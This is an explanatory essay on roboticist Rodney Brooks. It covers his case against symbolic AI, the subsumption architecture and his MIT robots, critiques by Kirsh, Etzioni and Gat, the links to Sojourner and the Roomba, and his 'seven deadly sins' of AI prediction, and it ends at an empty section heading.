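# Rodney Brooks: behaviour-based robotics and scepticism about AI hype

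## The argument against symbolic AI

Rodney Brooks is an Australian roboticist best known for arguing that engineers should build intelligence up from sensing and acting in the physical world, rather than from logic and stored descriptions. He received a doctorate in computer science from Stanford in 1981 and joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984. According to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, he directed MIT's AI laboratory, and then the larger computer science laboratory it became part of, from 1997 to 2007. He co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and then Rethink Robotics, which lasted from 2008 to 2018. He is now chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which makes warehouse robots. Since 2018 he has also published predictions with dates attached about AI, self-driving cars and spaceflight, and has publicly graded them every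 January. Long before that, he disagreed with his colleagues about what an intelligent machine needs to contain.

### The AI he attacked

In the mid-1980s most AI researchers assumed that a physical system that manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, had stated this as a hypothesis, which Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, called the symbol system hypothesis. A symbol is a token that stands for something one can name, such as an object, a property, a desire or a molecule. The reasoning program manipulates these tokens by rules, without regard to what they stand for. A human observer who knows what a token such as BANANA refers to supplies the meaning when reading the result.

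For a robot, the hypothesis suggests splitting the work among three parts. A perception module turns the camera's output into a symbolic description, a central system reasons over the description to produce a plan, and an action module carries out the plan. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, called this the sense-model-plan-act framework. Shakey, a robot of the late 1960s at the research institute SRI, worked this way, and so did the Cart at Stanford. Each built a model of its surroundings, and the planner could then work from the model alone. These robots had the most powerful computers available and moved through mostly static rooms that their builders had simplified, but they were still very slow. They used most of their computing for perception and model-building, and little for planning.

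Brooks was at least as bothered that the framework also let other researchers work on planning without a robot, trusting that "the vision guys in the white hats down the corridor" would one day deliver the symbols.

### Chairs, aortas and aeroplanes

*Intelligence Without Representation*, which Brooks finished in 1987 and published in 1991, is his best-known attack on symbolic AI. In it he complained that AI researchers were doing the hard part themselves. A planning program might be given the facts that a person can sit on a chair and that a person can stand on one. Those facts are enough for a stock puzzle in which a hungry person must reach bananas hanging from the ceiling. But a researcher has already picked out the chair from everything else in the room and decided that standing on it matters and its upholstery does not. Brooks considered this abstraction the essence of intelligence,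 and argued that once the researcher had done it there was "little for the AI programs to do but search". The right abstraction also depends on the task. A program that has to decide whether the bananas are rotten needs quite different facts from one that has to reach them.

Brooks's example of what symbolic AI leaves out was MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that diagnosed bacterial infections. If told that a patient had a ruptured aorta and was losing a pint of blood a minute, MYCIN would look for a bacterial cause, because it had no model of what a human being is. Doctors did have such a model, and they used it to give MYCIN only the cases it was suited to.

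This is a good argument against treating a program's success as evidence for symbolic AI. If the researcher has already abstracted the problem, that success shows much less than it seems to. The argument is weaker as a reason to design machines without symbols, because symbols might still be useful to a machine once it had done its own abstracting.

Brooks used evolution to argue that the neglected part was also the larger part. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago. Humans in roughly their present form arrived 2.5 million years ago and invented writing less than 5,000 years ago. Humans have therefore existed for less than a tenth of one per cent of the history of life. Brooks inferred that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He defined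 that essence as the ability to move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. This ability took up most of evolutionary history, so he concluded that it must be the difficult part.

Brooks illustrated this with a parable. Engineers trying to build a flying machine in the 1890s are transported to the 1980s, where they spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. They return knowing that flight is possible and start copying what they saw, including the seats and windows. Brooks thought his colleagues, who had a working example of intelligence in themselves, were likewise copying its most noticeable features. The parable is persuasive only if reasoning is as incidental to intelligence as seats and windows are to flight, which the evolutionary argument has to establish.

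### The world as its own model

As an alternative, Brooks proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that building an intelligent system requires grounding its representations in the physical world through sensors and actuators. Around 1990 he called the resulting approach nouvelle AI, but it became known as behaviour-based robotics. Each module in the robot links sensing to action and produces its own behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles. The designer improves the robot by adding modules.

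Brooks reported that once he had committed himself to grounding, the need for traditional symbols soon faded. His explanation, "the world is its own best model", became a slogan. A robot that relies on an internal model has to keep it accurate. When someone moves a chair, the robot must work out which of its stored facts have changed and which have not, a task that is awkward in formal logic and is known as the frame problem. A robot that looks again instead has no stored description to repair. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, but the robot must sense the right things often enough.

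Using the world as its own model works very well for whatever a robot's sensors can detect at the moment, but it gives the robot no way to represent the next room or what might happen tomorrow. Brooks's critics would emphasise this limitation.

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks pointed out that Alan Turing had considered in 1948 a thinking machine with television cameras, microphones and loudspeakers for a body. Turing judged it too large an undertaking and recommended games and codebreaking instead, since "they require little contact with the outside world". Brooks argued that later AI researchers mistook this practical choice for a principle.

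The neurological evidence concerned a patient known as TOB. When shown a picture of a dolphin, TOB could talk about its habitat and its use by the US military, but when asked in words alone what a dolphin is, he thought it was a fish or a bird. He had no such trouble with wheelbarrows. This is hard to reconcile with a single central store that holds knowledge regardless of how it came in. Brooks cautioned that, although the human arrangement is clearly sufficient for intelligence, nobody knows whether it is necessary, so neither camp may assume that its own design is the only one possible.

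### A weak claim and a strong one

*Intelligence Without Representation* distinguishes a conclusion, labelled (C), from a hypothesis, labelled (H). The conclusion is that in very simple intelligence, explicit representations and models of the world get in the way, and it is better to use the world as its own model. The hypothesis is that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction in building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems".

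A working robot can directly support (C), which is about simple creatures, but (H) covers most of intelligence, including ours. Inferring (H) from (C) requires the further premise that most human intelligence is the same kind of thing as an insect's, and the evolutionary argument provides nearly all the support for that premise.

The scope of (H) also depends on what "representation" means, which Brooks did not define. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review that borrows Brooks's title, pieced together his usage from several papers. Brooks was arguing against complete internal models of the world, explicit representations of goals, and symbols that a central reasoner can manipulate. In *Intelligence Without Reason* he protested that he had never ruled out representations in the form of partial models built for a particular task. So (H) is narrower than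 the title of Brooks's paper suggests.

This is still a very large claim, but Brooks stood by it. Some colleagues suspected him of exaggerating for effect while privately expecting a hybrid, with reflexes below and a symbolic reasoner on top, but he denied it. He thought the new approach could extend "to cover the whole story", including human intelligence, and that thought and consciousness would emerge without anyone programming them in.

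He was more open than most advocates about how far this went beyond the evidence. In 1990 he wrote that classical AI had shown sophisticated reasoning in simplified settings, and that its supporters hoped the ideas would carry over to messy ones. Nouvelle AI had shown simple behaviour in messy settings, and he hoped to extend it to sophisticated tasks. Both were empirical hypotheses. He asked for the same patience that classical AI enjoyed, arguing that it is unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess.

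### Were symbols the key invention?

Brooks raised an objection to his own evolutionary argument. Progress may have sped up at the end because evolution had hit upon symbols. If symbols were the key invention, AI researchers could skip the earlier stages and start with them. He answered that symbol-based mobile robots performed worse than physically grounded ones. He also said that symbols will not match a robot's sensors and motors unless their grounding is carefully built.

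The difference in performance was real. *The Engineering of Physical Grounding* (Brooks, 1993) puts the speed of mobile robots eight years earlier at one metre every fifteen minutes. By 1993 robots could navigate by vision at a metre per second, with less computation. But someone who thinks symbols made language and science possible need not expect them to help much with crossing a room. The robots support the claim that symbols need grounding, which an opponent can accept entirely while still believing that grounded symbols made language and science possible. Brooks's wording leaves this possibility open, since he says that grounding supplies the constraints symbols need to be "truly useful".

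Culture might also explain the timing, as Kirsh (1991) suggested in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, which appeared in the same journal volume as Brooks's paper. People who can talk pass on what they learn, and culture transmits information much faster than genes do. If so, the short history of human reasoning reflects the speed of transmission and is little evidence of how hard reasoning is to build.

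Jordanous recounts another objection to this inference, from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. According to the theory of punctuated equilibria, species change little for long periods and then a great deal in short bursts, so elapsed time is a poor guide to how much evolution accomplished. And if the time evolution took did show where AI researchers should begin, they could equally begin with the biological hardware of organisms and expect intelligence to follow. Jordanous looked for a reply from Brooks and found none. Brooks knew the theory, since he compared it to the fits and starts of AI research in *Intelligence Without Reason*, but he did not apply it to his own argument. (H) therefore needs better support than the length of time evolution took.

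### What tea-making requires

Kirsh was mainly concerned with human activity. He took Brooks to claim that about 97% of it needs no concepts, and asked which activities do. He preferred "concept" to "representation" because "representation" is such a slippery word. The wires in Brooks's robots carry signals that vary with edges and hand movements, and if that is enough for representation, the robots already have plenty of representations. Having a concept requires more, because a creature with the concept *red* can grasp that both apples and paint may be red, and can combine the idea with others to consider cases that are not in front of it.

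Kirsh conceded a lot to Brooks. A person doing a jigsaw puzzle, for example, hardly needs to plan, because a piece either fits or does not, and a correct placement never ruins a later one. Trying a doubtful piece even shows the player what to look for. Kirsh called such behaviour situation-determined and welcomed research into how much of life is like it.

But he listed five kinds of activity that seem not to be:

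- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict;
- taking precautions against things beyond the range of the senses;
- following a recipe or taking advice, which means understanding a situation from a viewpoint other than one's own;
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot;
- creative activity, including much of language.

Making tea combines steps that reflexes may manage, such as pouring and stirring, with steps that depend on more than what is visible in the kitchen. Before pouring, somebody has to know how many people are coming, find enough cups, and arrange the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlour. Kirsh had a similar worry about learning. A robot that recognises a Coke can by a red streak and a shiny circle cannot use that skill to recognise a coffee cup, whereas a more abstract description would reveal what the two have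 in common.

The closest answer in Brooks's work is Toto, a robot from his laboratory that built a map of landmarks and used it to travel to places it could not currently see. The map consisted of many small processes passing messages, and no central program consulted it. Brooks thought Toto showed that such systems can have expectations, plans and goals without symbols. Toto weakens Kirsh's point about things beyond the senses, but it does little to answer the tea example. Its map served navigation, and nothing in the design let the robot combine its information about corridors with a fact about guests.

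Kirsh's case also has a limit, which he acknowledged. A machine could in principle have the powers that come with concepts while containing nothing that an engineer would recognise as a symbol. So if he is right about tea, a robot that makes it needs more than layered reflexes, but the examples do not show whether it needs the central symbol processor that Brooks wanted to abolish.

### Does intelligence need a body?

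Etzioni's larger objection was to the robots. Two properties that Brooks defined in *Intelligence Without Reason* help explain this objection. A robot is situated if it deals with the here and now of the world, which directly influences its behaviour, rather than with abstract descriptions. It is embodied if it has a body and experiences the world directly, so that its actions immediately affect what it senses.

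Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, repeated the definitions and gave an example of each combination. A running program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither situated nor embodied. A robot that is thrown into the air and moves its limbs to cancel its own rotation, using an inertial sensor, is embodied but not situated. A robot with an expressive face that converses well, responding to how a person talks and moves, is situated but not really embodied, because it doesn't physically interact with its surroundings. His company's warehouse robot is both situated and embodied. It avoids people and vehicles, and lets anyone who takes its handle steer a heavy load with a light touch.

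In 1991 Brooks gave two reasons why AI needs a body. First, only an embodied machine has proved that it can cope with the real world, since a researcher using a simulation can always assume the difficulties away. Second, he thought that without a physical connection to the world, a machine's symbols lead only to more symbols, and nothing inside it means anything.

Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, argued that even if AI researchers should study complete agents in real environments, robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for their research. He counted operating systems and databases as real environments, and argued that experiments in them are cheaper and need less specialised skill. He proposed building "softbots", or software robots, and his group at the University of Washington did so. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes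 one that used file commands, mail and file transfer in place of limbs, and internet search tools in place of senses.

By Brooks's definitions, a softbot seems situated but not embodied. It meets his first reason for bodies fairly well, because nobody designed the internet to suit a research program. Work on an earlier softbot forced Etzioni's group to plan with incomplete information and to mix planning with action, problems that a tidy simulation hides. Brooks and Etzioni disagreed more about the second reason. A softbot receives a file name already in symbolic form, so it never has to get from raw sensation to "chair". Etzioni counted this as an advantage because he regarded such problems as thorny but peripheral, while Brooks considered them most of the subject.

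Brooks's only recorded response seems to be a dismissive remark in a 1997 interview, quoted by Jordanous, that he preferred "physical robots made of metal". Etzioni's choice of test bed has aged well, because today's agents built on large language models (neural networks trained to predict text) do so much through files and web pages.

### Embodied cognition

Brooks also wanted to change the study of human minds. Speaking to cognitive scientists in 1993, he complained that they had accepted reactive layers at the periphery and otherwise felt secure. He proposed to build a nearly humanoid head, with moving eyes, hearing and a dextrous arm, and use it to test whether abstract thought could grow out of patterns of sensing and movement. He treated it as an open question whether higher-level abstractions could be built that way at all without something like an inner language, though six years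 earlier (H) had more or less assumed that they could.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists were developing similar ideas under the name of embodied cognition, a family of views that the body and its surroundings do part of what older theories attributed to computation in the head. Before Brooks, the psychologist James Gibson had argued that perception does not require mental representations, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long denied that symbol manipulation could produce intelligence. Brooks contributed robots that others could cite as examples. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch cited them in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), one of the movement's founding books.

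The philosopher Andy Clark was sympathetic to much of this but more guarded. He observed that a sunflower benefits from turning to follow the sun, so it would count as intelligent if intelligence required only a useful reaction to the environment. Clark expected inner models to reappear as tasks become "representation-hungry", meaning that they concern things that are distant, abstract or non-existent. Kirsh's task of loading a tea tray in the kitchen for guests in another room is a modest example.

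## The robots and how they were controlled

Brooks's claim that simple creatures do better without a central model of the world depends on the robots he and his students built at MIT from 1984 onwards. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes their design, which he called the subsumption architecture. Engineers who followed the sense-model-plan-act framework had to build every stage before the robot could do anything. Brooks instead divided the work by what the robot should be able to do. His list of eight "levels of competence" began with avoiding contact with objects (level 0), wandering without hitting anything (level 1) and heading for distant places (level 2). Map-building came next, and the highest levels included making plans and reasoning about how objects behave. In 1986 he had levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2 working.

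Under this scheme an engineer builds a complete controller for level 0, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it again. The next layer consists of new parts that can read signals inside the layer below and replace some of them. If the new layer produces nothing in time, the old one keeps working as before.

### State machines and wires

Each layer is a network of augmented finite state machines. A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to another when a specified event occurs. Brooks added registers, which store incoming messages, and timers, which can also trigger a change of state. No machine in the 1986 program needed more than sixteen states.

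One module, named Avoid, waits until it has received both a force (from nearby obstacles) and a heading (where the robot should go). It adds the two and sends a motor command if the result is large enough to act on. Either way, it goes back to waiting.

Messages travel between machines along one-way "wires", which may be copper or software connections. A new message overwrites the previous one even if the receiving machine has not read it. Brooks later wrote that a machine might well send ten messages for every one that the receiver examined. The machines share no memory, and no central program supervises them.

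A higher layer takes control by attaching its own wire to an existing one. Under inhibition, a message on the new wire briefly blocks the old wire. Under suppression, the new message also replaces the blocked one, and the receiving machine treats it as if it came from the usual source.

The length of an override determined how long a failed layer could stay in control. In the version that Brooks described in 1990, the clocks on most of the robots ticked every 0.04 seconds, a machine could send at most one message per tick, and the override from each message lasted two ticks, or 0.08 seconds. A higher layer could keep its hold on a wire by sending a message at every tick. Once it stopped, for whatever reason, the lower layer regained control about 0.08 seconds after the last message. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel four centimetres in that time. In the 1986 design, a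 single message could hold a wire for a long period fixed by the programmer, so a failed layer could stay in control for much longer. Jonathan Connell, one of Brooks's students, came up with the improvement.

### Allen, step by step

Allen, the first of the robots, was a cylinder about 17 inches across with a ring of twelve sonar sensors. A separate computer did most of the processing and communicated with the robot by radio.

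Suppose that one obstacle is 1 metre ahead of Allen and another is 2 metres to its left. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.) Level 0 treats each sonar return as a force that pushes the robot away, with a strength that falls with the square of the distance. The obstacle ahead pushes Allen backwards with strength 1/1² = 1, and the one on the left pushes it to the right with strength 1/2² = 0.25. If we write each force as (rightward, forward), the sum is

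(0, −1) + (0.25, 0) = (0.25, −1).

This force has a strength of about 1.03 and points almost straight back, 14 degrees towards the right. If the strength exceeds the threshold for action, Allen turns in that direction and rolls away. A separate reflex stops Allen whenever something is directly in front of it while it is moving forward.

The wander layer generates a random heading every ten seconds or so. If it picks straight ahead, with strength 1.5, the avoid module adds this to the repulsion and gets (0.25, 0.5), so Allen moves forward, veering 27 degrees to the right. The new command suppresses level 0's command to run away but still includes the repulsion. If Allen comes within half a metre of the obstacle ahead, the obstacle's push rises to 4 and drives the robot back.

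The explore layer picks a distant place and sends a heading towards it, which suppresses the random heading. If the place is directly to the right and the pull has strength 2, the sum is (2.25, −1), so Allen moves right while backing away from the obstacle in front. This is not quite the heading the explore layer sent, so that layer uses the rotation of the wheels to measure where the robot has gone, and sends a correction.

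Adding forces can also leave the robot stuck. A pull of 1 towards a goal behind a wall 1 metre away cancels the wall's push. Brooks saw Allen stop in much this way when faulty sonar readings placed a goal beyond a wall. After the robot had been idle for a few seconds, another module started searching for a new goal.

Brooks reported that many repulsion formulas worked. In an earlier memo with the same title, Brooks (1985) had used the fifth power of the distance, which would cut the push from the left-hand obstacle from 0.25 to about 0.03. He had tested that version only in simulation. By 1986 the real robot had spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room without a collision, although he admitted that the moving obstacles had deliberately been kept slow. Two people working together could herd it through a doorway.

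### Later robots

Tom and Jerry were identical toy cars used to test how little computing the design required. Each had four infrared sensors that detected only whether something was within a set distance. A three-layer program fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates. The cars avoided obstacles, wandered, and chased moving objects, stopping before they hit them. They followed at a distance because one layer attracted the car to the target and another halted it, although no part of the program specified this behaviour.

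Herbert, which Connell programmed, was far more ambitious. It had 24 small processors, a laser scanner and an arm, and its job was to roam the offices, take empty soda cans from people's desks and bring them back. The behaviours did not send messages to one another. When the laser system found a can, it turned the robot to face the can, and the arm began to reach when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could give Herbert a can and the arm would retract as if the robot had found it.

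Herbert stored no information for longer than three seconds, yet it could find its way home. It followed navigation rules, such as turning left after going south through a door, and the distance between its fingers determined which rules applied. When it held a can, it followed a different set of rules, which Connell had designed to retrace the route.

Genghis was a six-legged walker that weighed about a kilogram and took twelve weeks from conception to completion. *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (Brooks and Flynn, 1989) explains how it walked. A raised leg swings forward and then lowers itself. Whenever one leg is forward, the others move back a little, and since they are on the ground, they push the body forward. Only the order in which the legs lift requires central coordination. The robot was controlled by 57 state machines, of which 48 were six copies of the same eight-machine leg controller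 and just five had any central role. Later layers of control used force sensors to adjust the legs to rough ground, and made the robot follow people by their body heat.

Genghis kept no running record of its body's position, even for a single leg, though an engineer might have expected a program to need one to work out where to put each foot. If a foot landed badly, the leg kept moving until it came free. In a related experiment, Pattie Maes and Brooks had a six-legged robot learn when to activate each leg behaviour, using a switch on its belly to detect falls. It learned to walk steadily after about twenty trials per leg, which took a minute or two in total.

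### Toto's map

The most important robot for Brooks's theory is Toto, a map-builder developed by his student Maja Mataric. As Toto followed the walls of an office, one set of behaviours recognised landmarks such as corridors. Each new landmark activated an unused behaviour, which then represented that place and linked itself to the behaviours for neighbouring places. To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button that activated the behaviour for the destination. Activation spread from there along the links, adding up distance. When the activation reached the behaviour for Toto's current location, it indicated which way to go next. According to Mataric's *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation*, this method finds the shortest path in a time proportional to the size of the map. She ran more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office, using a marker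 pen on the robot's base to record its path on the floor tiles.

Toto's map is a representation by any ordinary standard. Its parts stand for places, and the links between them correspond to routes. The map can also be wrong about where the robot is, and Mataric added behaviours to help Toto recover when it got lost. She called it a map representation in *Integration of Representation into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* (1992), while pointing out that her design removed the distinction between the map and the program that uses it.

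Brooks accepted this too, as long as nobody mistook the map for the central, symbolic kind he rejected. The difference in engineering is real, but accepting the map makes his position much less radical than his slogans. In *Doing Without Representing?*, Clark and Toribio (1994) argued that sceptics about representation had claimed more than their evidence supported, and that representations come in many kinds and degrees. Toto fits this description well. Luc Steels, another behaviour-based roboticist, suggested in *Intelligence with Representation* that robots may not need symbolic representations for much of sensing and movement, but that the issue becomes crucial for higher cognition.

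### What a demonstration can prove

In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, Brooks recalled showing colleagues a videotape of an early robot that he thought worked better than any other at the time. They dismissed it as a parlour trick that would never work anywhere else.

Brooks's robot Genghis walked over rough ground without a central model of its body, which is enough to refute any claim that this was impossible. But it doesn't show that Genghis walked well because it lacked a model, or that a similar robot with a model would have walked worse. Testing that would require two robots with the same body, sensors and task but different control systems. Brooks's papers report no such experiment. He compared his robots with older ones such as Shakey, which ran on older computers and carried out plans to reach particular goals, whereas his robot Allen spent much of its time wandering.

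Brooks conceded in 1990 that his group's work was hard to compare with other people's, because his group was tackling abilities in a different order. He was less patient with people who bet that a small change to the room would defeat his robots. He called the interest in obscure test cases "puzzlitis" and argued that handling them makes a robot more complicated and therefore less robust. This is a fair reply about contrived cases, but judging the robots in ordinary ones still requires failure rates, which he seldom gave.

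Brooks reported that Herbert had some tens of successful trials at finding cans, over 100 at picking them up, many hours of navigation, and one "finale" in which it did everything together. He blamed its limits on chips that worked loose from their sockets at least every fifteen minutes or so. In *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), Erann Gat called Herbert very unreliable and wrote that there was no record of it ever completing the whole task flawlessly. The two accounts may differ only over whether the finale was flawless. Either way, there is evidence of at most one run in which Herbert's behaviours worked together over a whole errand.

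### Why planning came back

In 1990 Brooks listed four problems that his approach had to solve soon:

- getting many behaviours, "more than a dozen" for example, to cooperate productively;
- combining information from several senses when a task really requires it;
- automating the design of the connections between behaviours;
- automating the construction of the behaviours themselves.

Brooks thought the first two would decide whether the approach could scale up even in principle. A year later he reported some progress. Maes had introduced a way of switching whole groups of behaviours on and off, and Brooks's group had added signals modelled on a lobster's hormones. He said this had provided "breathing room". An attempt to produce new behaviours through simulated evolution had failed.

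Gat, a roboticist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), argued that subsumption had hit a "capability ceiling". By 1998 no robot that used it had matched Herbert. He quoted an explanation from Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried the architecture and found it was not modular enough. Higher layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low layer can force an engineer to redesign every layer above it.

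In Allen, for example, the wander layer takes the repulsive force directly from level 0. An engineer who replaced the inverse-square rule with the fifth-power one would therefore also change how the robot wanders and explores, without editing the layers for those behaviours. Brooks's rule of never altering a finished layer avoids this problem, but only if the engineer gets each layer right before knowing what the later ones will need. Hartley and Pipitone also found that a low-level behaviour should sometimes override a higher one. Letting behaviours communicate through the world usually did not help either, because similar situations can require different actions depending on what the robot is doing.

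Gat also objected to the slogan that the world is its own best model. Sonar pulses can glance off a smooth wall and never return, so the wall seems to disappear. A robot that relies only on its current readings may then drive into the wall, so it would do better to remember that the wall was there a moment ago.

This led Gat to sort a robot's programs by what they need to store. Fast control loops, such as wall-following, store almost nothing. A sequencer keeps a record of what has happened and chooses which control loop to run next. A deliberator makes predictions and plans, which takes so long that the robot may change what it is doing several times before the deliberator finishes. At least three groups independently arrived at roughly this three-layer design around 1991. Connell, who had programmed Herbert, led one of them and built his middle layer out of subsumption.

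In a 1993 robot contest, a robot called Alfred, which had a three-layer control system, had to work out where it was in a maze, search for a coffee pot and deliver it. Alfred followed the walls and recorded its turns until the sequence matched only one place on its map. It was the only entrant to finish the event, although someone had to tell it when the pot was near because it had no sensor for coffee pots. One person wrote all of Alfred's code for the contest in three days.

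Gat was not neutral, since he had designed one of the three-layer systems, and a single contest is not a controlled experiment. But Alfred's rivals did at least face the same maze. Brooks had already rejected such hybrids in 1991, arguing that a reactive layer only postpones the point at which the symbolic planner fails. That objection would be stronger if Alfred had relied mainly on its planner. The planner did simple exhaustive searches of a small maze, and Gat considered it a virtue of the design that such simple planning was enough.

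### From rover swarms to Sojourner

*Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* applied the lessons of Genghis to space. Brooks and his colleague Anita Flynn proposed replacing a single large planetary rover with many mass-produced ones weighing one or two kilograms each. A light rover is cheap to launch, and a mission with dozens of them can continue after losing a few. "Out of control" meant free of control from Earth. Signals take minutes or more to reach another planet, and they thought a robot reacting to forces on its own legs would be more reliable than one waiting for instructions. They also imagined a hundred rovers digging up lunar soil for years before any astronauts arrived.

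MIT Technology Review's *Honey, They've Shrunk the Rover* (1998) links this work to Sojourner, the rover that landed on Mars in 1997. JPL had been planning a half-ton machine that might have cost up to $10 billion. David Miller, an AI researcher there, hired Colin Angle, the student who had built Genghis, for a summer. Angle built Tooth, a small robot with less than $500 worth of parts, which collected foam cups and carried them to a light. Miller's team then put Tooth's control system into Rocky III, a six-wheeled outdoor rover that could drive off, scoop up soil and return it to a mock lander. KISS Institute for Practical Robotics' *Rocky Micro-Rovers* reports dozens of such missions.

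Behaviour control suited these machines because it needed little computing. Ivlev, Gat and colleagues (1994) explained that small robots could carry only small computers, mainly because of the power computers use. But Tooth and Rocky III had already departed from subsumption, with higher layers that advised the lower ones instead of overriding them. Gat reported that the two robots ran many dozens of trials without failing, but acknowledged that Herbert had attempted something harder.

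After Miller's group lost control of the project, JPL chose more conventional methods for Sojourner. Morrison and Nguyen's *On-Board Software for the Mars Pathfinder Microrover* describes a program with a single control loop, which carried out commands sent from Earth. An operator studied stereo images from the lander and picked the points for the rover to drive to. The rover moved in short steps, stopping between them to scan the ground with lasers and build a rough height map. It also kept a long-term memory of its location. A few reflexes, such as the response to a bumper touching something, interrupted the loop. Even the hazard-avoidance system stayed off for the first few days on Mars, according to SpaceWar's *Sojourner's "Smarts" Reflect Latest in Automation* (1997).

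Sojourner is much better evidence for small, cheap rovers than for subsumption. It weighed about ten kilograms, cost $25 million and sent back data for three months, when officials had cautiously projected one. But NASA sent only one rover, and operators on Earth directed it.

### The Roomba, and what is left of subsumption

The Roomba came closer to the original idea. iRobot, which Brooks, Angle and Helen Greiner had founded in 1990, launched the robot vacuum cleaner in 2002. The early models had no map of the home. They spiralled, followed walls and set off in new directions after bumping into things, and a priority order determined which of these simple behaviours controlled the wheels. Given enough time, this covered most of a floor, and a missed patch did little harm. Vacuuming is an almost ideal task for this kind of robot, so the Roomba's success is weaker evidence that the approach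 would work for harder tasks. In 2015 iRobot added a camera and a map to its top model so that it could clean in rows and return to where it had left off.

iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, under a plan that gave ownership to its main manufacturer, the Chinese company Picea. Amazon had abandoned a deal to buy iRobot nearly two years earlier, and cheaper rivals, many of them with laser-based mapping, had taken much of its market. Its failure is not a verdict on subsumption, since its better models had used maps for a decade.

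Few robot makers in 2025 and 2026 would build a whole controller out of subsumption layers, but parts of the idea are in common use. Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package, plans routes over a map, but its collision monitor bypasses the planner and can stop the robot directly based on sensor readings. Another open-source program, twist_mux, ranks the sources of a robot's speed commands. If the top-ranked source sends no commands for a set time, the next one takes over, which is almost the same as the suppression rule of 1990.

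The newest controllers learn their behaviours from data. Helix, which the company Figure announced for its humanoid robots in 2025, combines a large vision and language model running seven to nine times a second with a smaller network that controls the joints 200 times a second. The large model sets goals for the smaller network but does not override its output, which makes Helix closer to Gat's design than to Brooks's. Training also automates much of the construction of behaviours, the last item on Brooks's 1990 list. It uses neural networks, which Brooks described in the same paper as completely unrelated to his approach.

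## Why he thinks AI forecasts and fears of extinction are mistaken

By 2017 neural networks were the main source of excitement about AI, and Brooks thought most of that excitement was misplaced. That September, Brooks (2017) published an essay on his blog about seven mistakes people make when they predict AI's future. MIT Technology Review ran a version in October as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. A news story had just forecast that robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years, and that the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the US would fall from a million to 50,000. Brooks wrote that the number of robots doing that work at the time was "ZERO".

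He also had in mind larger predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a person, and of the singularity, the point at which machines become better than people at AI research and improve themselves at a runaway pace. Other predictions were of disaster, caused by machines whose goals conflict with ours or that actively dislike us. Brooks had always believed AGI was possible in principle, but thought it was much further away than most commentators did.

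### Errors of reasoning

Imagining magic, mistaking performance for competence and trusting "suitcase words" are errors of reasoning, and would be errors however quickly AI improved.

To explain the first, Brooks imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton in a Cambridge chapel. Newton watches it glow, play church music and display his annotated copy of the *Principia*. He can't explain any of this, so he has no idea what the phone can't do. He might suppose it turns lead into gold, and he wouldn't guess it needs charging. Brooks said his debates about AGI often went the same way. People told him he did not understand how powerful it would be, and no evidence could count against that.

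He is right that this is not an argument. But Newton would be just as wrong to insist that the phone could not carry his voice to another continent. Someone who has no idea how AGI would work likewise has little reason to be confident that it would be harmless.

Brooks argues that people wrongly infer broad competence from a program's good performance on one task. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the caption but could answer neither question. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) gave the earlier example of a program that correctly labels a picture of a baby but would apply the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts.

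Current models can answer the Frisbee questions easily, so the gap Brooks described can close. Anyone who assumed in 2017 that the labelling programs could answer them was still wrong. If a machine's abilities are not bundled together as a person's are, a silly mistake about small numbers also reveals little about what else it can do.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called words with many meanings "suitcase words", and "learn" is an example. Learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune, and neither is much like machine learning in 2017, when engineers had to prepare the data and design a new learning structure for each problem. Someone who reads that a machine "learns" may confuse these meanings and picture a child. Brooks listed more than twenty verbs that can mislead readers in the same way, including "reason", "understand" and "play".

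Brooks criticises forecasts, including those about AI, that extend an exponential curve without asking what drives the growth. He calls this mistake "exponentialism". Between 2003 and 2007, the storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes to 160. Ten more doublings would have produced a 160,000-gigabyte iPod by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Growth stopped once an iPod could hold anyone's entire music collection. Exponential growth can also reach a physical limit, or turn out never to have been exponential.

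Brooks also claimed that nothing like Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, was driving AI. He called the success of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) "an isolated event" that had taken thirty years to arrive. He said there might be other such events, but no law governed how often they would occur. This claim has held up poorly. By November 2026 Brooks himself was writing of "tremendous success after success" from neural networks and reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards.

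### How long adoption takes

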